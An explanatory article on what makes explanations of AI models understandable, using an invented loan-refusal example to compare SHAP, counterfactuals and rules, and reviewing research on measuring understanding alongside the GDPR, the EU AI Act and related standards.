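# Understandability in human-centred AI: what it requires and how it is measured

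## Background: explanations of AI models and the people who read them

In AI research, understandability is the degree to which an explanation of an AI system gives a specified group of readers the abilities they need in dealing with that system. The readers may be engineers who maintain the system, professionals who act on its outputs, or people whose loan or treatment depends on it. Understandability is a topic in explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops ways to make AI models intelligible to people. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) surveyed about 400 publications and called understandability the field's most essential concept. It defined an explainable system as one that produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear to a given audience. By this definition, an accurate explanation that serves a data scientist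 well can be useless to a bank's customer.

### Why people cannot read many models directly

A machine-learning model turns inputs, called features, into an output. For example, a bank's model might take facts about a loan applicant, such as income and existing debt, and return a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means repayment looks more likely, and the bank might lend to applicants who score 75 or above. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) cites a European Banking Authority figure that 54.12% of European banks used AI for credit scoring and creditworthiness assessment in November 2024. The European Central Bank (ECB) noted in November 2025 that no banks had reported using generative AI for credit scoring, and that they relied on well-established machine learning instead.

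Logistic regression, the older tool for the job, multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. A credit officer can see how such a model works from its coefficients. If the coefficient for income, in thousands of pounds, is 0.05, each additional £1,000 multiplies the odds of repayment by e^0.05, or about 1.05, for every applicant, whatever their debt.

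A boosted-tree model such as XGBoost, which often predicts default better, has no coefficients of this kind. Training produces a long series of small decision trees, each a set of yes-or-no questions about one or more features, and the model's output is the sum of the trees' outputs. Anyone can follow one tree, but income may appear in hundreds of them, alongside different features each time, so no single part of the model contains the effect of income. Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one needs a second, simpler model that approximates it. An explanation computed after training for a model that people cannot read directly is called a post-hoc explanation.

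The bank could also avoid the problem by choosing a readable model. Schwartz, Wang and Fang used a post-hoc method to select the ten most important features in a set of consumer loans, which cut the number of features by 88.5%, and then trained readable "glass-box" models on those ten. These models performed about as well as the XGBoost model with all the features. One of them, the Explainable Boosting Machine, essentially makes its prediction by adding up one curve per feature, and anyone can plot the curves. However, this result comes from one dataset, and a bank that keeps its complex model still needs post-hoc explanations.

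### One refusal, explained in several ways

In this invented example, a bank's model scores loan applicants using only their income and existing debt. An applicant who earns £40,000 and owes £8,000 scores 70, so the bank refuses the loan. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the same three levels of debt occur in the same proportions at every income.

| Existing debt | Share of applicants | Score at an income of £40,000 | Average score over all incomes |
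|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 76 | 70 |
| £8,000 | 25% | 70 | 45 |
| £30,000 | 25% | 18 | 15 |
| Average | | 60 | 50 |

The most direct way to find out what the model does with debt is to change the debt and run the model again. The third column shows the results for this applicant, with income held at £40,000. The score falls from 76 to 70 to 18. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, which draw one such curve for each case. An older method, the partial dependence plot, draws only the average of the curves, shown here in the fourth column. This average can be badly misleading. Goldstein and colleagues simulated data in which the outcome rose with a feature for about half the cases and fell for the rest, and the average curve made the feature appear to hardly matter. Both columns in the table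 fall, but by different amounts. A debt of £8,000 lowers this applicant's score by 6 points and the average score by 25. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes of patients' risk curves that curves that are not parallel indicate an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the others.

A counterfactual explanation picks out one point on such a curve, where a change to the input would have changed the outcome. For this applicant, it might be "With no existing debt, your score would have been 76 and the bank would have lent." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this form because it gives people something to act on without describing the model's internals. Several counterfactuals usually fit one case. If the applicant would have scored 75 with the same debt and an income of £45,000,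 that is also a true explanation of the refusal. Which explanation is more helpful depends on whether the applicant can clear the debt or get a raise sooner. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell therefore doubted that the smallest change is always the best one to report.

Rules, by contrast, state what would keep the outcome the same. "If income is below £45,000 and existing debt is £8,000 or more, the bank refuses" covers this applicant and many others. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) called such rules anchors and judged them by precision (how often the model's output stays the same when the conditions hold) and coverage (how many cases meet the conditions). Raising one tends to lower the other, because a rule with enough conditions is perfectly precise but covers only this applicant. Still, for a model of 400 trees that predicted people's incomes, two short rules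 described the output with high precision on 65% of the possible inputs.

The most common kind of explanation is feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. LIME, one of the two standard methods, fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs on cases similar to the one being explained and reports the coefficients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin objected that readers of linear LIME explanations cannot tell how far from the original case the coefficients still hold.

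SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint gain among the players who produced it. Here the players are features, and the gain is this applicant's score minus the average score. SHAP needs a score for every combination of known and unknown features. When a feature is unknown, SHAP averages the score over the values found among applicants. The table gives all four scores: 50 with neither feature known, 60 with only income, 45 with only existing debt and 70 with both. A feature's credit depends on whether it is added first or second, so SHAP averages the credit over both orders.

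| Order in which the features become known | Score | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 50 → 60 → 70 | +10 | +10 |
| Debt, then income | 50 → 45 → 70 | +25 | −5 |
| Average | | +17.5 | +2.5 |

The two numbers add up to the 20-point rise. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the analyst has fixed what "unknown" means, only Shapley values combine this property with two others: a missing feature gets zero, and if the model changes so that a feature has more effect on the output, that feature's number does not fall. There are two orders to average for two features and 3,628,800 for ten, so software relies on approximations or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

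Debt's SHAP value is positive, yet debt taken alone lowered the score by 5 points, and this applicant's ICE curve falls with every step up in debt. An applicant who reads "+2.5" as "my debt helped" will leave the debt where it is, although paying it off would lift the score to 76 and secure the loan. The arithmetic is correct, because SHAP measures against averages, and at an income of £40,000 a debt of £8,000 scores 10 points better than the average debt. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. For model classes as flexible as neural networks, and without further assumptions, a person who sees only SHAP values cannot count on doing better than a random guess at whether raising a feature would raise the output. For such questions they recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which is how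 an ICE curve is drawn.

The choice of what "unknown" means matters just as much, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes this point about the whole family of methods. Suppose the bank's analyst treats an unknown debt as no debt instead of averaging over applicants. The four scores become 70, 76, 45 and 70, income gets +15.5, and debt gets −15.5. Both this pair of numbers and the earlier one are correct Shapley values for the same model and applicant, but a reader cannot interpret either pair without knowing which comparison the analyst chose.

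### The readers and what they want to know

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a credit-approval demonstration built at IBM. The demonstration gives a different explanation to each of three kinds of reader with an interest in a bank's model.

Data scientists build, check or maintain models, and mostly want global explanations, which cover the model as a whole, rather than local ones, which cover a single output. In the table above, they would want to know whether the collapse between £8,000 and £30,000 reflects real defaults or a few odd records.

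The credit officer is a domain expert who knows lending but usually not machine learning. Officers want to check whether a recommendation is justified for the applicant in front of them. To help, Arya and co-authors suggested another kind of explanation, which shows similar past applicants whom the bank approved. If earlier officers had written down their reasons, a model could also learn to give reasons in the same terms, for example with a phrase lenders use instead of a combination of feature values.

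Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell listed three things an explanation can do for the affected person, here the applicant: help them understand why the decision was made, give them grounds to contest it, and tell them what to change to get a different result. These purposes can require different content. For example, an applicant whose file contains the wrong debt figure needs to know that the model used that figure, and advice to pay off the debt would not help.

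Designers of human-centred AI are meant to start with people like these. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) describes an approach that attends to human values, needs, knowledge and roles from design through to use, and that aims to enhance what people can do, under their control, rather than replace them. The approach treats automation and human control as separate dimensions of a design, so more of one need not mean less of the other. The term "human-centred" has no settled definition when applied to explanations. In *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Hughes, Jia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 papers that propose principles for human-centred explainable AI and concluded that it is a design process, not a technique. So none of the methods described earlier is human-centred by itself. A bank would be taking a human-centred approach if it found out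 what its credit officers decide, and with what information, before choosing between a curve and a rule.

### Judging an explanation

Fidelity, also called faithfulness or correctness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. It depends only on the explanation and the model, so an explanation can have high fidelity even if no reader understands it.

Researchers need to test whether readers understand an explanation, and Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted the possible tests into three levels. In the most demanding, which they called application-grounded, real users do their real task. For example, credit officers would decide on actual applications with the explanation at hand, and the researcher would count how many of the model's errors they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a baseline for comparison,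 which is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped.

Human-grounded tests use human participants but simplify the task. For example, lay participants might see an explanation, then predict the model's output for a new applicant. These studies are cheaper, can draw on far more participants, and suit general questions, such as which form of explanation people understand best under time pressure.

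Functionally-grounded tests involve no people. The researcher computes a score, such as the number of conditions in a rule or a measure of fidelity, and uses it as a stand-in for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question, when a method is still immature, or when an experiment would be unethical. Results at one level of testing may not hold at another. A short rule is better than a long one only if shortness helps the people who use it, and a success with lay participants carries over to credit officers only if the simplified task kept what makes the real one hard. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed both links between levels as open problems.

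## What it means to understand an explanation

Before researchers can test whether people understand an explanation, they have to decide what people should understand from it. A credit officer looking at SHAP values might know what "existing debt" covers but misread the number beside it, or read the number correctly and still have little idea how the bank's model behaves.

### Features, explanations and models

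The applicant in the running example earns £40,000, owes £8,000 and scores 70, five points short of a loan. Suppose the debt is a £5,000 car loan and £3,000 on a credit card, and the bank explains the refusal with the counterfactual "With no existing debt, your score would have been 76." An applicant who thinks "existing debt" means card balances might pay off the card, apply again and be refused again. The explanation was accurate and easy to read, but the applicant misunderstood one of its features. The Feature Understandability Scale, a questionnaire, covers only this level of understanding.

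An applicant who knows exactly which debts count can still misread the explanation, for example by taking debt's SHAP value of +2.5 to mean that the debt helped. Such mistakes happen even when an explanation leaves nothing out. A drawing of a small decision tree shows the entire model, yet *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) cites research in which people without technical expertise misread these drawings by taking the feature at the first split to be the most important one.

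A data scientist would read the +2.5 correctly, but nobody can work out from +17.5 for income and +2.5 for debt that the score would fall to 18 at a debt of £30,000. A person can therefore understand an explanation fully and know little about the model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from image recognition. A model classifies a 20-year-old as a young adult, and a heat map highlights the person's teeth. Viewers can see which part of the picture mattered, but not whether the model responded to white teeth or to a smile.

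Conversely, an officer who has seen thousands of scores could predict new ones quite well without being able to read a SHAP chart.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, proposed to describe understanding by what a person can do with respect to an AI system, because nobody can observe a state of mind directly. They began with four criteria for a definition that XAI research could use:

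1. It should make sense to all the disciplines involved, so that lawyers and computer scientists mean the same thing by the word.
2. It should be versatile, since a rejected applicant and a developer need different kinds of understanding.
3. Researchers should be able to measure it in studies.
4. It should make clear how understanding contributes to the things people want explanations for, such as fairness.

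Abilities do well on the first criterion because several fields already rely on them. Philosophers have linked understanding why something happened with the ability to explain it in one's own words and draw conclusions about similar cases. Teachers judge what students understand by what they can do with the material. In psychology, Rozenblit and Keil asked participants to explain everyday objects and found that they had overestimated their understanding of them.

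To meet the second criterion, Speith and colleagues sorted the abilities into six clusters. Their example is a hiring system, but the clusters apply equally well to credit scoring.

| Ability | What the person can do | A credit-scoring task that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Tell what a piece of information refers to | Say that 70 is this applicant's score and that a loan requires 75 |
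| Assessing | Judge when an output, or something else about the system, is inadequate | Spot the refusal in which the model used a debt that the applicant had already repaid |
| Predicting | Anticipate what the system will do | Estimate the score of a new applicant who earns £40,000 and owes £30,000 |
| Intervening | Work back from a goal to the change that would achieve it | As an applicant, find an income and a debt that together reach 75; as a data scientist, change the model so that more debt never raises the score |
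| Explaining | State causes, or describe how the parts work together | Tell the applicant why the score is 70, including that the effect of debt depends on income |
| Designing | Specify the parts of a system that meets given requirements | Write a scoring formula that meets the bank's targets for accuracy and fairness |

Training another boosted-tree model would not count as designing, because the data scientist would not have specified how it works.

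Speith and colleagues draw the clusters as a pyramid, with recognising at the bottom, intervening and explaining side by side near the top, and designing above them. The order is only a tendency. A data scientist may be able to explain a score by tracing it through every tree, yet be unable to assess whether 18 is reasonable for someone who owes £30,000. Not every explanation should aim for the top of the pyramid. An applicant who wants a loan next year needs to intervene on the inputs and has no use for designing.

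Researchers have tested the middle levels of the pyramid, and they call a test of predicting "forward simulation". In most studies, they take recognising for granted, and either choose participants who know the format or teach it to them first. This is a weakness because lay readers may not recognise what a correlation matrix or a heat map shows. Speith and colleagues knew of no experiment that tested designing.

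The account is most useful where it links understanding to people's goals. An applicant who suspects discrimination has to assess what led to one refusal. An outside auditor has to assess the statistics of the whole system and predict whether it will keep meeting the chosen standard of fairness. A developer who wants to make the system fairer has to intervene in it. "The model must be understandable so that it is fair" could refer to any of these goals, and each calls for a different explanation.

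Krishnan criticised ability-based definitions in 2020, arguing that abilities are more plausibly a consequence of interpretability than interpretability itself. The same could hold for understanding, since someone might understand a model but lack the words to explain it. Speith and colleagues accept that abilities may not capture the whole concept of understanding, and claim only that they capture enough of it to be useful. This seems sufficient for a bank, because an officer whose understanding never shows in what they do will not catch the model's errors.

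Krishnan would also rather pursue goals such as fairness directly than through understanding. This is somewhat persuasive for fairness, because an auditor can compare approval rates between groups without anyone understanding the model. It is much less persuasive for human oversight, which, as Speith and colleagues point out, requires certain people to understand the system.

### Knowing that and knowing how

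*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) divides understanding differently, into comprehension and enabledness. Comprehension is knowing that something is the case and being able to put it into words. Enabledness is knowing how to do or decide something. Both range from shallow to deep, and a person can have one without the other. Native English speakers know when to use "I am reading" instead of "I read", but many could not state the rule. A learner may know the rule and still get the verb wrong in conversation.

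Buschmeier and colleagues apply the distinction to an imagined bank customer who knows how to read counterfactuals but knows nothing about lending. The customer enters an income, a loan amount and other details, and the system rejects the request. The customer reaches comprehension by asking what would have happened with a different income or loan term, and so learning that the inputs depend on one another and that small changes to several of them may work better than a large change to one. After more experimenting, the customer reaches enabledness and can predict decisions and work out which loans they could get. They stress how much prior knowledge this example assumes. The customer had to know how to interpret a counterfactual and how to use a series of them systematically, and a conventional explanation tool helps with neither.

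In their view the extreme mismatches are rare, because applying knowledge deepens it and deeper knowledge makes people more capable. They also concede that comprehension can be observed only through something a person does, even if that is just answering a question. This brings them close to Speith and colleagues in practice, but they add a useful check. If people complete a task but cannot say how or why they did it that way, their comprehension is probably shallow. A study that recorded only credit officers' decisions would not detect such shallow comprehension.

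Sokol and Flach define explainability as insights that lead to understanding. They argue that a person can observe a transparent process and replicate it without understanding it. They compare this to John Searle's Chinese Room, where someone who knows no Chinese produces correct replies by following written instructions.

A bank could set up something similar by giving a clerk a printout of every tree in its credit model. The clerk would answer the yes-or-no questions, add up the results and arrive at 70 for our applicant. The clerk could also work out the model's score for every other applicant without noticing that debt matters.

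Speith and colleagues anticipate a version of this objection. They recommend asking participants to rephrase explanations and predict a range of counterfactual cases, because people can repeat an explanation without understanding it or guess an output by luck. They also rule out self-reports, which cannot distinguish a sense of understanding from the ability. These precautions would detect repetition and lucky guesses, but the clerk would still pass any number of prediction questions. A researcher would have to take the printout away or test a different ability, for example by asking what an applicant should change.

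How much someone needs to understand about a system depends on what they have to do with it. Sokol and Flach borrow a distinction between functional mental models, which are enough to operate something, and structural ones, which include how and why it works. For a light, a functional model includes knowing that the switch turns it on, while a structural model also covers the electrical circuit. A credit applicant can manage with a functional model of the credit system, but a data scientist who has to repair it needs a structural one.

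### Comprehensibility as a test score

Logic-based machine learning, in which programs learn explicit rules, has an older definition of understanding that leads directly to a way of measuring it. In 1988, Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. The weak criterion requires a system's predictions to improve with more data. The strong criterion also requires the system to express what it has learned in symbolic form, such as rules. The ultra-strong criterion further requires those rules to improve people's performance beyond what they achieve by studying the data alone.

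The bank's boosted-tree model meets the weak criterion. A program that produced readable lending rules would meet the strong one. The program would meet the ultra-strong criterion only if officers who had studied its rules judged new applicants better than officers who had studied only past cases.

Three decades later, *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reported the first experimental demonstration of a system that met it. Its definition of comprehensibility is modelled on the reading tests that schoolchildren take. The comprehensibility of a rule P for a population S, written C(S, P), is the mean accuracy with which people from S classify new cases after studying P briefly, without seeing it again.

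The participants were 43 cognitive science students, who worked on a made-up chemistry problem whose hidden rule had the same structure as "grandparent". One group of 22 first tried to find the rule from examples, and only one student succeeded. The other 21 then answered an average of 1.76 out of 7 questions correctly. After reading rules that a program had learned from the same examples, they averaged 5.24. A second group, who saw the rules from the start and took the test only once, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower than 5.24. Practice on the first test therefore cannot account for most of the first group's improvement. All the students had a good background in logic and in Prolog, a logic programming language, so the result is weak evidence of how well credit officers would understand such rules.

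In Speith and colleagues' terms, a score of this kind mostly measures predicting. Another experiment in the same paper suggests how far predicting can be from knowing what a rule means. Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students rules for family relations under meaningless names such as "p", and asked them to supply a proper name as well as answer questions. The 50 students who correctly named the grandparent rule averaged 6.56 out of 7, and the 23 who got the name wrong still averaged 5.04. Many of the wrong names were near misses such as "grandfather", but these students were applying the rule fairly well while mistaken about what it defined. Despite the wording of the definition, the page with the first question displayed the rules again, so students could to some extent work through them as the clerk does.

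### A relation between explanation, reader and task

These accounts disagree about what understanding is, but they all define understandability relative to a reader. Muggleton and colleagues include the population in their formula. For Sokol and Flach, readers understand by using their background knowledge to reason about what the system reveals. Speith and colleagues add the purpose, which determines which abilities matter. Understandability is therefore a relation between an explanation, a group of readers and a task. The counterfactual "With no existing debt, your score would have been 76" is understandable to most applicants trying to get a loan, but to hardly anyone trying to audit the model.

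Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (*In Terms of Explainability*, 2026) tried to turn this kind of definition into requirements for engineers. They define an explanation as information that helps a representative member of a target group understand something in a given context and with a given goal. From this and earlier work they derive nine requirements. For example, the target group must be able to comprehend the presentation and interpret the content, the system should be able to adapt the explanation's timing and scope, and it must be correct. They later tighten the definition to require that the information be provably correct and contribute measurably to understanding.

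The weak point is the condition for understanding that Leue and colleagues take from Speith and colleagues. Under this condition, a person understands something if and only if they have "one or several understanding-related abilities". Taken literally, this means that an applicant who recognises 70 as a credit score already understands the refusal. Speith and colleagues avoid this by asking which ability the purpose requires, and a usable specification would have to name that ability. No one has yet tested the requirements with users either, and Leue and colleagues checked them against two imagined traffic scenarios.

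A short explanation doesn't always help the reader with their task. In the credit example, "Your score was 70 and you needed 75" is shorter than any explanation in the previous section, but it doesn't help the reader raise the score. Much research on rule learning has nonetheless treated short explanations as understandable. Unlike the relational definition, this approach leaves out the reader and the task, so a program can measure understandability by counting conditions. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) notes that the field rarely addresses comprehensibility beyond equating it with simplicity.

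The family-relations experiment gives less support to the idea that shorter rules are easier to understand. The rule for "great-grandparent" took eight lines, or three with a helper concept meaning "parent". The rule for "ancestor" took only four lines with or without the helper, but it refers to itself: an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor. Across all 78 students, scores averaged about 6.2 out of 7 for great-grandparent and 4.2 for ancestor. Shortening the great-grandparent rule improved scores only in the most difficult experimental condition, and that effect was not statistically significant. The ancestor questions always came last, so tiredness may have contributed to the low scores. Readers' knowledge of Prolog also mattered. In a pilot with 16 computer science students who knew it better, 13 answered every question correctly, including those on ancestor.

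In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) tested when a learned rule helps. They measured its effect as the accuracy of people who studied an explanation based on the rule minus the accuracy of people who learned from examples alone, so a negative number means the explanation did harm. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands and resources to keep participants from relying on experience, and compared 29 online participants who received explanations with 29 who did not.

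| Positions the player could win in | Gist of the rule | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One move | Make the move that wins | No clear benefit |
| Two moves | Threaten to win in two places while the opponent threatens nothing | Better play |
| Three moves | Make one threat, then reach a position that wins in two moves | Worse play |

The shortest rule did not help, and Ai and colleagues argue that this is because applying it takes as much effort as solving the problem without it. The longest rule had seven parts when written out in full, more than participants could take in, and seeing it made them do worse. From these results, Ai and colleagues describe a "cognitive window": a rule can help only if it is small enough for the group to learn and takes less effort to apply than solving the problem without it. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) traces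 the idea to Michie, who used the term "human window" for programs that balance storage and computation in a way people can understand.

The limit on size varies with the readers. In their written answers, the online participants could rarely describe more than two parts of the longest rule, while a small group of university students managed up to four. Ai and colleagues estimated the limits from the same experiment they used to test the theory, so the limits still need to be tested with new readers. In earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, explanations had no consistent effect. They suggest that this was because the adults already knew the game and the middle-school pupils could not absorb so much information.

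The harm from the three-move rule shows that simplicity matters. But how simple an explanation has to be depends on who reads it, and which parts can be left out depends on what they need it for. Sokol and Flach, for example, consider a shallow decision tree explainable to someone who knows how to follow one and what the features mean. For a tree too deep to follow, they suggest having an algorithm search it for a similar case with a different outcome. The result amounts to a counterfactual, which a rejected applicant could use, but a data scientist looking for errors elsewhere in the tree would still need the rest of it.

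## How laws, standards and specifications ask for understandability

Much like the accounts above, EU law treats understandability as a relation between an explanation, a reader and a task. Most of the relevant provisions name a reader and something that reader must be able to do. None specifies how well the reader must do it, so courts, standards bodies and banks have to work that out.

### The applicant's right to an explanation

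The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. If a bank in the EU refuses a loan by computer alone, Article 15 entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 12 requires the bank to give it in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, in clear and plain language. Lawyers long disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because that phrase appears only in the regulation's preamble.

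The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The phone company had refused the contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment firm, found the customer not creditworthy enough. The firm told the customer that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected any further details. The score it disclosed suggested very good credit standing, so it could hardly have come from the assessment that led to the refusal.

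An Austrian court found in 2019 that the firm had broken the law, but the firm disclosed nothing more. A second court, which had to enforce the ruling, asked an expert what the firm had to disclose to the customer. The expert said it had to disclose at least the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to the customer on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value.

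The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that people do have a right to an explanation, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies it, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It reasoned that people must understand the reasons for an automated decision to make full use of their GDPR rights to express their view of it and contest it. A bank would therefore not meet this requirement by sending our applicant a printout of every tree in its model.

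The Court suggested that telling the customer how far a change in their data would have led to a different result could be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. An example that seems to fit is "With no existing debt, your score would have been 76 and the bank would have lent". Debt's SHAP value of +2.5 does not seem to fit, because the applicant cannot tell from it what a change in debt would do. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court added that the customer must be able to understand which of their data the firm used and how.

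An explanation has to be true as well as intelligible, because the Court requires it to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The phrase "equal weighting" was easy to understand but apparently did not describe the real assessment. The Court also read the word "meaningful" broadly. The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant", and the English and German words can mean both intelligible and valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them.

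Trade secrets can limit what the customer sees, but the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides to decide how much access to give. Austria's rule denying access whenever a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

US law reaches a similar result through a more specific rule. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the principal reasons. It cannot say only that the applicant missed the qualifying score, for example by scoring 70 when 75 was needed.

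### Readers in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those that score people's creditworthiness. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. A bank that buys a scoring model is a deployer.

Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 13*, providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers. Some of these requirements conflict, since a complete account of how income and debt interact in a boosted-tree model would not be concise. The article does not specify an explanation method, and providers must describe a system's ability to explain its outputs only "where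 applicable".

In the European Commission's text, *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee the system be enabled to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's recommendations. In a bank, credit officers might watch individual decisions while data scientists watch the model as a whole. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the purpose of this oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. To serve that purpose, a credit officer needs to know what a score of 70 means and also notice when the model has counted a repaid debt.

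The European Commission's text of *Article 86* lets people affected by a decision, such as rejected applicants, ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even if the decision is not solely automated, so it can cover a refusal by an officer who consulted the score. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The two rights overlap more than they appear to, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

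Article 86 does not state what the applicant should be able to do with the explanation. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the Court's reading of "meaningful" carries over from the GDPR, and that an explanation should let people recognise possible breaches of the AI Act and complain about them. The argument from purpose is good, although the judgment itself interprets only the GDPR. BEUC's application of it is harder to accept, because BEUC wants explanations to help consumers discover biased data or poor validation. An explanation detailed enough for that would probably be too long for most applicants to use, and the information would be more useful to an auditor.

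### Which duties apply now

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed Articles 13 and 14. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

| Provision | Reader | What the reader must be able to do | Start for credit scoring |
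|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 12 and 15 | Person subject to a solely automated decision | Understand the reasons well enough to respond to the decision and contest it | Applies now |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployer | Interpret the output and use it appropriately | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Staff who oversee the system | Understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, resist over-reliance, interpret the output correctly | 2 December 2027 |
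| AI Act, Article 86 | Person adversely affected by a decision based on the output | Not stated | 2 August 2026, with little effect so far |

The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026 under the European Union's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Its effect today is doubtful because of the amended Article 111. For high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date, the Act binds providers and deployers only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date on. This includes every credit model now in use. Read literally, the rule means that no private bank has to give an Article 86 explanation yet, and that a bank that never redesigns its model may never have to. For now, a rejected applicant has a stronger legal basis under the GDPR.

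Article 4 already requires banks to take measures to support AI literacy among the people who operate their AI systems. The Omnibus rewrote this article and added that banks need not guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual. A bank could probably comply by running a course, without checking whether its officers can interpret a score afterwards.

### Standards and specifications

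The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NIST IR 8312) in 2021. Under these principles, a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs ("explanation"). The intended audience should be able to understand this explanation ("meaningful"), and it should correctly reflect how the system produced the output ("explanation accuracy"). The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output ("knowledge limits").

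Explanation accuracy is the same as fidelity. It is separate from the accuracy of the output, since an explanation can accurately show how the model reached a wrong score. It is also separate from being meaningful. In the Austrian case, the formula would have been accurate but not meaningful to the customer, whereas "equal weighting" was understandable but apparently inaccurate. A bank therefore has to test whether its explanations are both accurate and meaningful.

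Unlike NIST's principles, ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 specification from two international standards bodies, covers how to choose an explanation method. It gives guidance on which methods suit the objectives of different stakeholders, such as industry, policy makers and end users, over an AI system's life cycle. A bank would still need to find out whether the method it chose works for its own officers.

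European standards could eventually settle what counts as understandable enough. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards for the high-risk requirements without undue delay. Until a standard specifies how to test whether an overseer interprets output correctly, banks will have to devise their own tests.

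### How lawyers judged real explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked experts on the GDPR to judge explanations that a bank could send to a customer. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on German credit data and explained its refusals in four ways. A global SHAP chart showed which features mattered across all customers, and a local one showed which mattered for a refused customer. DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, produced two altered versions of that customer that the model would have accepted. LORE, a rule-based method, gave one rule for the refusal and another for a different outcome.

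Nine experts completed a questionnaire in the role of the bank's legal consultant, and six interviews followed. Each expert saw the global chart and two of the three local explanations.

| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Enough for the customer to contest the refusal? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | No | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Evenly split | Mostly no |
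| DiCE counterfactuals | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | Mostly no |
| LORE rules | 4 | Equal numbers against and undecided | Opinions varied |

Counterfactuals did best on contesting the refusal, which fits the Court's suggestion. But one expert thought they would please customers by telling them how to improve their creditworthiness, without helping anyone assess the risk of discrimination. Our applicant would learn that the bank would grant the loan if the debt were gone, but not whether it treats men and women alike.

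Several experts struggled with the explanations, and one complained that they were hard "even [for] me, who has read a paper or two". They suggested plain text alongside the charts and a layered format that lets readers ask for more detail. Some also wanted the bank to justify its decision, for example by showing that it had respected the law. None of the four methods provides such a justification, because they describe how the model uses a feature, not whether the bank should use it.

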